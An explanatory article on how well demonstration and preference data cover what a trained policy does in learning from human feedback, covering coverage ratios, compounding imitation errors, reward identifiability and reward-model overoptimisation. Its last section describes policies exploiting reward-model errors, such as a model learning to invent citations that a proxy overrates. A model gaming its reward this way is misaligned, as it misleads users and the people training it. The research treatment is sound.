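# Coverage of human preference data and demonstration data in learning from feedback

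## Demonstrations, comparisons and the meaning of coverage

Learning from human feedback is a way to train AI systems on tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. People convey the goal instead, mostly through demonstrations or comparisons. A demonstration is an example of the task done well, which the system learns to imitate. A comparison is a judgement that one of two attempts, usually made by the system itself, is better than the other. A collection of comparisons is called preference data. Developers use both kinds of feedback to turn language models into assistants, and researchers also use them to train robots and game-playing agents.

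A system trained on demonstrations or comparisons learns from the behaviour in its data. Coverage is how well a dataset represents the situations and choices that matter for the system being trained. Driving demonstrations recorded only on dry roads cover wet roads poorly, however many there are.

### Policies, states and trajectories

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) introduces the terms with a thermostat example. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on and off. The policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results when the policy runs.

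In the video game Pong, the state is the position and movement of the ball and the two paddles, an action is a move of one paddle, and a trajectory is a stretch of play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on Pong and six other Atari games. The policy received the last four frames of the screen, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. Each action affects later states, so a good player and a poor one soon face different states even if their games began alike.

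For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the trajectory is the prompt with its whole response. Theorists often treat the entire response as one action, as *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) does. This simplification loses little because no outside event occurs between one token and the next. The probability of a response is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

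### From demonstrations to a trained policy

The standard recipe for language models dates from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are examples of the answers the model should give. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to make those answers more probable, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, or behavioural cloning in robotics and games. It produces the reference policy, which is the starting point for the later training steps.

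Next came the comparisons. The model produced several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. From the rankings the researchers fitted a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as

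$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}, \qquad g = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The predicted chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on $g$, the gap between their scores. With a gap of 0, each response has an even chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance with a gap of 1 and an 88% chance with a gap of 2. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable. Christiano and colleagues applied the same formula to pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, adding up the predicted reward over the steps of each clip. They also allowed for a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is plainly better. Even with an allowance for error, the model cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because it places all responses on one scale.

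In the last step, reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards the responses with higher scores. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts here and needed no human labels for them. The reward model is only an approximation to human judgement, however, and training too hard against it leads to overoptimisation, in which the score rises while quality as people judge it falls. The usual guard is a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Training then maximises

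$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second. To compute it, one draws responses from $\pi$, divides the probability that $\pi$ gives each response by the probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. As Lambert derives, this objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the scores:

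$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges this solution to express the score of a response as $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$, plus a term that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Substituting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for training the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

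Training recipes have grown a good deal since 2022. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, which uses about a million demonstrations, most of them written by stronger models, and about a million preference pairs. The recipe then applies a round of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Leading laboratories now run many such rounds. The basic order remains, and with it an important feature of the InstructGPT data, in which most comparisons were between outputs of the fine-tuned policies themselves. The reference policy therefore determined which responses people could judge.

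### The coverage ratio

Song and colleagues put a number on coverage. Let $\mu$ be the data source, the distribution from which the responses in the dataset came; often it is the reference policy. The coverage ratio of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},$$

with the maximum running over all responses to all prompts that can occur. A large value means that the policy often gives some response that the data source rarely produces. The ratio cannot fall below 1, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a dataset whose ratio for the best policy approaches 1 as expert data. At the other extreme the data source never produces something that the best policy does. The ratio is then infinite, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the data alone cannot support consistent improvement.

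Some theorems require a small ratio only when the best policy is in the numerator, while others require it for every policy that training might consider. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the second requirement as a guarantee that no candidate policy puts much weight on actions the reference policy rarely samples. Song and colleagues call this stronger condition global coverage and contrast it with a local version, which applies only to policies near the reference policy.

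The word "coverage" also hides a difference in what the data might be missing.

**Prompts, or starting situations.** The ratio above takes the prompts as given, so it can't show whether the dataset lacks some kind of prompt. In the InstructGPT comparisons, 45.6% of the prompts asked for free-form text and 1.9% asked the model to extract information from a document. Nearly all were in English. A model can still handle some kinds of prompt that are rare in its data. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in the fine-tuning data. They considered this a promising sign, based on qualitative probing.

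Every game of Pong begins in much the same way, so starting states are easy to cover. The states that come up after a few hundred actions are harder. For agents, theorists therefore measure coverage by how often each action is taken in each state. If $d^{*}(s,a)$ is the share of its time that the best policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $d^{b}(s,a)$ is the same share in the data, the coverage ratio becomes the maximum of $d^{*}(s,a)/d^{b}(s,a)$ over all states and actions. Language models also reach later states, such as a half-finished proof with an error in its third line or a conversation in which the user has just objected.

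A dataset may contain the right state but not the right response, or action, in that state. For language models, this problem gets worse as responses get longer, because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. If the best policy is twice as likely as the data source to pick each of ten particular tokens, it is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely to produce all ten.

### An example with three responses

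Suppose the reference policy gives one of three responses to a prompt, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. People like the third best, and the best policy chooses it with probability 0.80. The KL penalty keeps this probability below 1. If the first two responses have equal scores, the solution given earlier gives the third a probability of 0.80 when its score exceeds theirs by about $6\beta$.

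The ratio for the third response is 0.80/0.01, or 80. The other two responses share the remaining 0.20 of the probability, so their ratios cannot exceed about 0.2 and 2.2, and the coverage ratio is therefore 80.

Suppose the reference policy generates 500 pairs for people to compare, drawing the two responses in each pair independently. A pair lacks the third response with probability $0.99^2 = 0.9801$, so about 10 of the 500 pairs contain it.

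| Responses in the pair | Probability | Expected number in 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First and first | 0.8100 | 405 |
| First and second | 0.1620 | 81 |
| First and third | 0.0180 | 9 |
| Second and second | 0.0081 | 4 |
| Second and third | 0.0018 | 1 |
| Third and third | 0.0001 | 0 |

About 409 of the pairs show the same response twice, so judging them is wasted effort. Most of the remaining pairs compare the first response with the second, which is of little help in training a policy that should give the third.

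The ten useful pairs may not settle the matter either. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a score gap of $6\beta$ is 0.6, and by the Bradley-Terry formula people prefer the third response only about 65% of the time. The third response would fail to win a majority of its ten comparisons in roughly one dataset out of four.

Suppose instead that an expert who follows the best policy writes 1,000 demonstrations. About 800 of them show the third response. The 500 pairs also contain 1,000 responses, but only about 10 of those are the third. The best policy therefore has a coverage ratio of about 80 (800/10) when measured against the pairs, and a ratio of 1 when measured against the expert's data.

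One can also read the ratio as a number of attempts. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the best. In the example, 80 draws from the reference policy have a 55% chance of including the third response, and 300 draws have a 95% chance.

Chen and colleagues prefer a measure that is less sensitive to rare responses than the maximum ratio. If the example included a fourth response that the best policy gives once in a thousand times and the reference policy once in a million, the maximum would jump from 80 to 1,000, even though the best policy rarely gives that response. Their measure, the coverage profile, is the probability that a response drawn from the best policy has a ratio of at least N. In the original example, it is 0.80 at N = 50, which indicates a serious problem. At N = 100 it is zero,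 and adding the fourth response raises it only to 0.001.

Outside examples like this one, nobody can calculate the ratio exactly, because the best policy is what training is meant to find. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends approximate diagnostics instead. Counting identical responses also makes little sense for long texts, which almost never repeat word for word, so the three responses are best thought of as three kinds of answer. A model can also apply what it learns from one response to similar ones. Song and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this lets training find the best response even when the dataset does not contain it. A high ratio therefore suggests that learning will be slow or unreliable, but does not prove that it will fail.

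### The practical problem

Human time limits how many comparisons can be collected. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds over an average comparison, so 500 comparisons at that speed take 25 to 42 minutes. For the third response to appear 800 times, as it does in the expert's demonstrations, people would have to judge about 40,000 pairs from the reference policy, which would take 33 to 56 hours. Text takes longer to judge than a short clip. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, with some prompts costing over ten dollars.

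The example that favours demonstrations assumes an expert who already follows the best policy, and some tasks have no such expert. A person cannot easily demonstrate a backflip in the body of a simulated one-legged robot, but Christiano and colleagues taught one to do it with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. They collected the comparisons during training, so the clips reflected the agent's behaviour as it changed. Offline data, which is collected before training and then stays fixed, lacks this advantage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that methods that sample from a fixed reference policy can learn no more than the original dataset contains.

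Someone planning to train a policy must decide how to divide a fixed number of hours of human attention between demonstrations and comparisons, which prompts to use, and which version of the policy to sample responses from. They want the data to cover what the trained policy will do.

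## What demonstrations cover and what comparisons cover

Demonstrations cover the states that a competent person reaches. A good driver stays in lane, so a hundred hours of recordings may never show a car with two wheels on the verge, or how to steer it back. Comparisons cover the behavior of whatever system produced the attempts being compared. If a half-trained policy drives onto the verge in one clip and stays on the road in the other, a person can mark the first as worse, but that judgment does not show how to steer back either.

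### How imitation errors compound

Supervised learning assumes that a model will be given the same kinds of examples in use as in training. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that imitation breaks this assumption, because a policy's actions determine which states it reaches next. They proved that errors can then compound, with a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the task's length.

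The argument is short. Let $H$ be the horizon, the number of steps in the task, and let each step on which something is wrong cost 1. In the states that the expert visits at step $t$, the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon_t$. The average of these probabilities over all the steps is the error rate $\varepsilon$. Until its first mistake the policy is in states that the demonstrations cover, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the policy may be in a state that no demonstration shows. In the worst case it never recovers, and it loses that step and all the later ones, $H-t+1$ in total. Adding up over the steps gives

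$$\text{loss} \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1) \le H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon H^2.$$

A policy that recovered immediately after each mistake would lose only one step each time, or $\varepsilon H$ in total. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, that is a loss of 1. The quadratic formula, $\varepsilon H^2$, gives 100, which is every step of the task.

A policy can lose that much if it always takes a wrong turn at the first of 100 steps but would copy the expert perfectly at the other 99. It is right 99% of the time when tested on the expert's recordings, but when it drives by itself, it never reaches a state in which it is right. A policy loses less if it instead has a 1% chance of a mistake at every step. The chance that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is then $1-0.99^t$, and if it never recovers, it loses about 37 of the 100 steps on average.

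Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several rounds, gradually passing control from the expert to the learned policy. They tested it on a racing game with a human expert and on Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planner as the expert.

### When longer tasks need no more demonstrations

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain imitation can often avoid the quadratic bound that had long made researchers distrust it on long tasks. The analysis counts mistakes per trajectory. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the policy departs from the expert at least once during the task, and let $R$ be the largest total reward available in the task. The loss is then at most $R\rho$, because a departure can at most lose the whole reward. The policy with the wrong first turning has a $\rho$ of 1, even though its per-step error rate is only 0.01.

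The remaining question is how fast $\rho$ falls as demonstrations accumulate. Foster and colleagues analyse training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the demonstrated actions a low probability. Developers already use this loss to train language models. Suppose that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and that the expert's policy is one of $|\Pi|$ candidates that the learner can represent. After $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

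$$\text{loss} \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound does not depend on the horizon. For example, if a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, there are a million candidate policies, and $\delta = 0.05$, then about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within ten percentage points of the expert's, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

The bound can still depend on the horizon $H$ through $R$ or $|\Pi|$. If the task pays up to 1 at every step, $R$ equals $H$. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, with no shared parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ also grows in proportion to $H$. The bound then grows as follows.

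| | Total reward fixed | Reward at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters shared across steps | does not grow with $H$ | grows as $H$ |
| Separate policy for each step | grows as $H$ | grows as $H^2$ |

Almost all practical systems are in the first row, including language models, which use the same weights for every token. Foster and colleagues also prove that for some classes of policies in this row, interactive methods such as DAgger, which ask the expert what to do in states the learner has reached, cannot improve on the bound.

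When the expert's behaviour is random, as human behaviour usually is to some degree, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed accuracy can again grow as $H^2$ if there is a reward at every step, even with shared parameters. Foster and colleagues show that no algorithm avoids this in general. Fewer demonstrations are needed if the expert's random choices hardly affect the outcome, as when a writer picks between two equally good words.

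Their experiments agree with the theory. On a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, policies trained on a given number of demonstrations did no worse relative to the expert as the task got longer. The pattern on language generation was similar but less clear. But the experts in the two control tasks were themselves policies trained by reinforcement learning, which are probably easier for a neural network to copy exactly than a person is. The theorem requires the expert to be among the candidate policies, and Foster and colleagues warn that it may not capture the practical difficulties that arise when the expert isn't. The theorem also doesn't extend what the demonstrations cover. It limits how often a policy leaves the covered states and assumes the worst possible outcome when it does.

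### The information in one comparison

Comparisons can cover some of those states, because a policy in training makes many mistakes that people can judge. If a chatbot invents a citation in one response and not in the other, a single judgement in favour of the other response is direct evidence that inventing citations is bad. Demonstrations by honest writers show this only indirectly, by containing no invented citations. But a comparison gives no direct evidence about behaviour that nobody sampled, and it cannot expose a fault that both responses share.

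Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe both kinds of feedback with one formula. A person chooses an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, and better options are exponentially more likely:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\lambda r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\lambda r(c')}}.$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how rational the person is. When it is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is large, the person almost always picks the best option. For a comparison, $\mathcal{C}$ contains the two trajectories on the screen, and with $\lambda = 1$ the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. For a demonstration, $\mathcal{C}$ contains every trajectory the person could have produced. A demonstration is therefore a choice from a vast set of alternatives that nobody displays, and a learner that guesses the wrong set will draw the wrong conclusions.

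Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to reach a goal near a rug. In the comparison, the person prefers a path that goes round the rug to one that crosses it. This rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug, but it gives no information about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path round the rug rules out the same rewards and also those that penalise reaching the goal, since the person could have gone somewhere else. It also rules out rewards for getting the rug dirty, because some of the alternatives graze the rug.

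A comparison has two possible answers, so each answer carries at most one bit. It carries a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand and the person never errs. People err more often when the scores are close, so an answer carries about 0.16 bits at a score gap of 1 and 0.47 bits at a gap of 2. Singling out one of 1,000 candidate rewards takes at least ten error-free answers, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. At 0.16 bits per answer, it takes more than 60.

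A demonstration with 100 steps and four possible actions per step picks out one of $4^{100}$ sequences, which is 200 bits, while a choice between two options gives at most one bit. Only part of the 200 bits concerns the reward, since a person would take many of the same actions whatever they wanted. The imbalance is still large, and Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls it an important limitation of comparisons in robotics, where human data is expensive. The same thesis gives the main reason to use comparisons anyway, which is that people often demonstrate badly because robots are awkward to steer, have many joints to control at once, or require more attention than a person can give.

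### Ruling out rewards

A learner can copy demonstrations or treat them as evidence of what the person wants. Inverse reinforcement learning takes the second approach and looks for rewards under which the demonstrated behaviour is the best available. Demonstrations and comparisons then both rule out candidate rewards.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons rule out more rewards than unlimited demonstrations. Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who knows the answer should choose examples for a learner. In their setting, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of rooms a robot cleans and the number of windows it washes.

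Suppose a cleaning robot has three possible plans if it starts on the ground floor and one if it starts upstairs. The owner values a room at 2 and a window at 1, but the robot does not know these values.

| Plan | Starts | Rooms | Windows | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | ground floor | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Q | ground floor | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| R | ground floor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S | upstairs | 0 | 3 | 3 |

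The unknown weights are $w_r$ for rooms and $w_w$ for windows. Doubling both changes no ranking, so only the direction of the pair $(w_r, w_w)$ matters, and at first it can be any point on a circle. One comparison, such as P over Q, removes half of the circle. A demonstration on the ground floor shows that P beats both Q and R, so $w_w \ge 0$ and $2w_r + w_w \ge 0$. This leaves 32% of the circle, including rewards under which cleaning a room is slightly bad, because the windows in P can make up for the rooms. A demonstration upstairs rules out nothing, since S is the only plan there.

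Comparisons can rule out more weights than demonstrations can because they can also rank plans that an expert would never choose. Preferring Q to R means that $w_w \le 2w_r$, which cuts the remaining share to 18%. Preferring Q to S, which starts from a different state, means that $3w_w \le 2w_r$, which cuts the share to 9%.

The general proof is similar. A demonstration implies that an optimal trajectory is at least as good as the alternatives from the same starting state. A complete set of comparisons includes those rankings, along with rankings between inferior trajectories and between trajectories that start in different states. Larian and colleagues assume that at least one of the extra rankings does not already follow from the demonstrations, so the set of rewards consistent with the data becomes strictly smaller. The proposition is close to a truism, because more constraints leave fewer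 rewards. Its practical value depends on whether anyone can obtain the extra rankings.

Comparisons often don't cover every ranking. In preference data for language models, people usually compare responses to the same prompt, so rankings across starting states are missing. Rankings among inferior responses are available, but only for responses that the sampled policy produces. Larian and colleagues show the effect in an experiment with a small grid world where touching lava was by far the worst outcome. Randomly chosen pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so many of the comparisons were useless. Emergency stops, in which a person halts the robot, gave better results there because people mostly pressed the button just before the robot entered the lava.

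The proof also assumes an unlimited number of queries. Larian and colleagues tested smaller numbers in a grid world with two features, giving the learner between 1 and 20 randomly chosen queries and repeating each setting 100 times. Demonstrations ruled out the most candidate rewards at every number of queries. A single demonstration narrowed the candidates to a thin wedge, while comparisons came close to demonstrations only at 15 queries or more. The study counted a demonstration and a comparison as one query each, although a demonstration may take a person much longer.

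### Small budgets and careless people

Random queries put comparisons at a disadvantage, since a well-chosen pair can be far more useful than an average one. Jeon and colleagues ran a simulation in which the learner chose its own queries. The simulation used eight grid worlds of 25 by 25 cells, four for learning and four for testing, with rewards that depended on cell colour. At each turn, the learner selected the query expected to rule out the most candidate rewards. One version of the learner could request only demonstrations, another only comparisons, and a third either. Each version made 10 queries, and the results are averages over 50 different true rewards.

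The first demonstrations quickly narrowed the set of possible rewards, but later ones narrowed it little further. Comparisons worked more slowly but more precisely. The learner with access to both ended with fewer possible rewards than the one limited to demonstrations, and with smaller average and worst-case losses in the test worlds. It also reached this result in fewer queries than the learner limited to comparisons. It tended to ask for demonstrations first and comparisons later, an order that researchers had chosen by hand for Atari games.

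The simulated people in that experiment never made a mistake, and neither did those of Larian and colleagues. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) varied the rationality $\lambda$ and calculated how much a learner could expect to gain from the most informative demonstration request and from the most informative comparison. The expected gain was larger for demonstrations when people were highly rational and larger for comparisons when they were erratic, even though both tasks always had the same $\lambda$.

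The cause is the number of options. Suppose a person can demonstrate any of 100 behaviours. The one they want is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The learner already knows that the wanted behaviour is one of four candidates, and can ask for either a demonstration or a comparison between two of the candidates. The formula for rational choice gives the following values.

| Rationality $\lambda$ | Behaviours available | Gain from a demonstration | Gain from a comparison |
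|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.07 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 8 | 100 | 1.9 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 2 | 10 | 0.43 bits | 0.24 bits |

With $\lambda = 2$ and 100 behaviours, the person demonstrates the right one only 7% of the time. About nine times in ten, they show one of the 96 behaviours that the learner had already excluded, and it learns nothing. A comparison leaves out those 96 behaviours. With $\lambda = 8$, the person demonstrates the right behaviour 97% of the time, so one demonstration nearly settles which of the four remaining behaviours is right, which is worth two bits. Cutting the options from 100 to 10 also makes demonstrations more informative than comparisons again.

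Comparisons are only useful, though, if they involve something that matters to the person. Ghosal and colleagues study an artificial problem in which the reward can vary along several dimensions and the person cares about only one. With a single dimension, comparisons beat demonstrations at every level of rationality, as long as the person has some less informative options to demonstrate. With many dimensions, the learner is likely to ask about one the person doesn't care about, and demonstrations can then be better. In their example, the switch happens at a $\lambda$ of about 1.

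Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations are the better starting point when people make no errors and little is known about the reward, and Ghosal and colleagues also favour demonstrations under those conditions. As the learner rules out possible rewards, it can choose more informative comparisons. Comparisons have a further advantage when a person finds the task hard to perform but easy to judge, and starting with demonstrations may then be a mistake.

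Few studies have tested whether real people differ in this way between the two tasks. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to give five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, in a grid world whose controls sometimes slipped during demonstrations. The participants judged comparisons almost perfectly and had more trouble demonstrating. But the researchers had deliberately made demonstrating hard, so the study does not show how common the difference is.

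The paper showed that a learner does better if it estimates each person's rationality for each task. Overestimating rationality does more harm than underestimating it, because the learner then treats mistakes as deliberate choices. In one simulation, demonstrators were both short-sighted and too sensitive to extreme rewards. A learner that set the rationality parameter $\lambda$ to 1 had a regret of 0.37, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than random behaviour. Fitting $\lambda$ to the demonstrators' behaviour cut the regret to 0.11.

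### What neither source can identify

Some uncertainty about the reward remains no matter how much feedback is collected. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the rewards consistent with the feedback the "feasible set" and use "partial identifiability" for cases where this set contains more than one reward. An optimal demonstration is consistent with every reward under which the demonstrated policy is optimal. An error-free comparison is consistent with every reward that scores the preferred option at least as high as the other. Given both, the feasible set is the intersection of these two sets, so adding feedback can shrink it but never enlarge it.

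A reward of zero everywhere always fits the feedback, because it makes every policy optimal and every pair tied. Learning algorithms need another rule to exclude it. Multiplying a reward by any positive number also leaves the feedback unchanged, so error-free answers give the order of two trajectories but not directly how much better one is.

Human error helps reveal how strongly people prefer one option to another. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 88% prefer A to C, the difference in reward between A and C is twice that between A and B. But the formula for rational choice contains only the product of the reward and $\lambda$, which measures how consistently a person chooses the higher reward. A careful person with weak preferences and a careless person with strong ones can therefore give the same answers, and collecting more answers won't distinguish them. Ghosal and colleagues estimated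 $\lambda$ separately by first asking people to pursue a reward that the learner already knew. This approach fails for some biases. When the simulated demonstrators were extremely short-sighted, every candidate reward explained their behaviour about equally well.

If people only compare a language model's responses to the same prompt, adding 5 to the reward model's score for every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. The comparisons therefore can't show whether a typical answer to a medical question is better than a typical poem. Demonstrations can't either, because each one is also a choice among responses to a single prompt. This ambiguity doesn't affect training with a KL penalty, because the added constant cancels, but it matters to anyone who uses a reward model to rank responses across prompts.

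The environment can also limit what feedback reveals about the reward. If the cleaning robot's house contains no vases, no feedback collected there will show how much the owner would mind a broken one. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if a second environment can produce differences between trajectories that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but fails in the second. Even among 200 random layouts of a two-by-three grid, the amount of ambiguity about the reward varied widely.

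The remedy is to collect feedback in more varied environments. Larian and colleagues built an algorithm that first picks the environments that reveal the most about the reward, then picks queries within them. In one set of 50 grid worlds, whether it used only demonstrations or only comparisons, the algorithm learned rewards that led to optimal behaviour in the ten worlds held back for testing. Spreading the same number of queries at random over the training worlds gave clearly worse results. The algorithm relied on a teacher who knew the true reward, so the experiment is better evidence of what well-chosen environments can achieve than of how to choose them in practice.

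How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the policy whose worst loss, over all rewards in the feasible set, is smallest. If even this loss is too large, the feedback is inadequate for the purpose. After all the comparisons in the cleaning example, a window could still be worth anything from zero to two thirds as much as a room. Every reward in that range ranks plan P first or equal first, so the robot loses nothing by choosing P in the original house. In a second house, it might have to choose between cleaning four rooms and washing seven windows. The owner would prefer the rooms, by 8 to 7, but a robot that valued a window at 0.6 of a room would wash the windows. One comparison between those two plans would show which the owner prefers.

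## How narrow coverage harms a trained policy and how to detect it

Errors in a reward model do little harm until someone trains a policy to maximise its scores. The model is most accurate on the kinds of response that people compared. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, so the policy drifts towards kinds that were rare in the comparisons, where some scores are too high and others too low. Training favours the overrated responses and drops the underrated ones, so these errors do not cancel out. If the overrated responses are bad enough, quality falls while the score keeps rising.

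Suppose the reference policy invents a citation in one response out of 1,000. A dataset of 500 response pairs then has a 37% chance of containing no such response. Without an example, the reward model may score these responses above ordinary ones, perhaps because answers with citations are usually good. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of such a response by $e^{\Delta/0.1}$, where $\Delta$ is its score advantage over ordinary responses. An advantage of 0.6 raises the share of responses with invented citations from 0.1% to 29%, and an advantage of 1 raises it to 96%. If the reward model instead underrates a rare kind of response by the same amount, training makes that kind rarer, and at worst the policy misses an improvement.

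*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the optimised policy's responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives evidence that this gap causes some of the damage. The researchers retrained the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to comparisons whose responses the current policy was likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks without new human comparisons.

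### Comparisons collected only at the start

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested whether it matters when comparisons are collected. Their standard method was to collect them throughout training. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy acting at random, and the rest showed the policy as it learned. For the Atari games, the first 500 comparisons showed random play. In one ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what it contributes, they gathered every comparison at the beginning of training.

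A program answered the queries using the task's true reward, so human error did not affect the results. Training used 700 answers for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game. The researchers averaged the results over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games. They described this variant's performance as poor and published the scores only as learning curves.

In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers attributed this to the policy visiting different states as it learns, so that a reward model fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward. A random player probably loses many more points than it wins, so early clips would show much more about losing than about winning. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback during training.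 Later Atari experiments with frozen reward models had similar problems.

Random play is an extreme case of narrow coverage. Language models start from a competent reference policy, so comparisons collected at the start cover more of what the trained policy will do, but the same problem still appears if training goes on long enough.

### Overoptimisation curves

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained several policies against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty. People then compared the policies' summaries with summaries written by the posts' authors. With light optimisation, people liked the policies' summaries more. With heavier optimisation, people's preference for them fell short of the reward model's predictions and then declined, until the reward model's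 scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

Human judgements are too expensive for mapping such curves in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against a proxy and measured quality with the gold model. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ for constants fitted separately to each method, the gold score followed

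$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The first formula applies to best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the proxy picks the best of $n$ responses, and the second to reinforcement learning. Best-of-$n$ quality peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for example, quality peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 responses, and is back at its starting level at 16, or about 24 million responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

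Two kinds of error affect these curves. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, true quality then rises by half as much as the score, so noise of this kind cannot explain a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's failures outside its training data. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary responses that longer answers are better, then apply that rule to lengths at which it no longer holds.

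With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of all sizes did little better than chance. Beyond that point, widening the data with more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did no better than a single pass.

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can start to decline before the first pass through the data is complete. DPO can also provably fail when the comparisons cover only part of what the policy might do.

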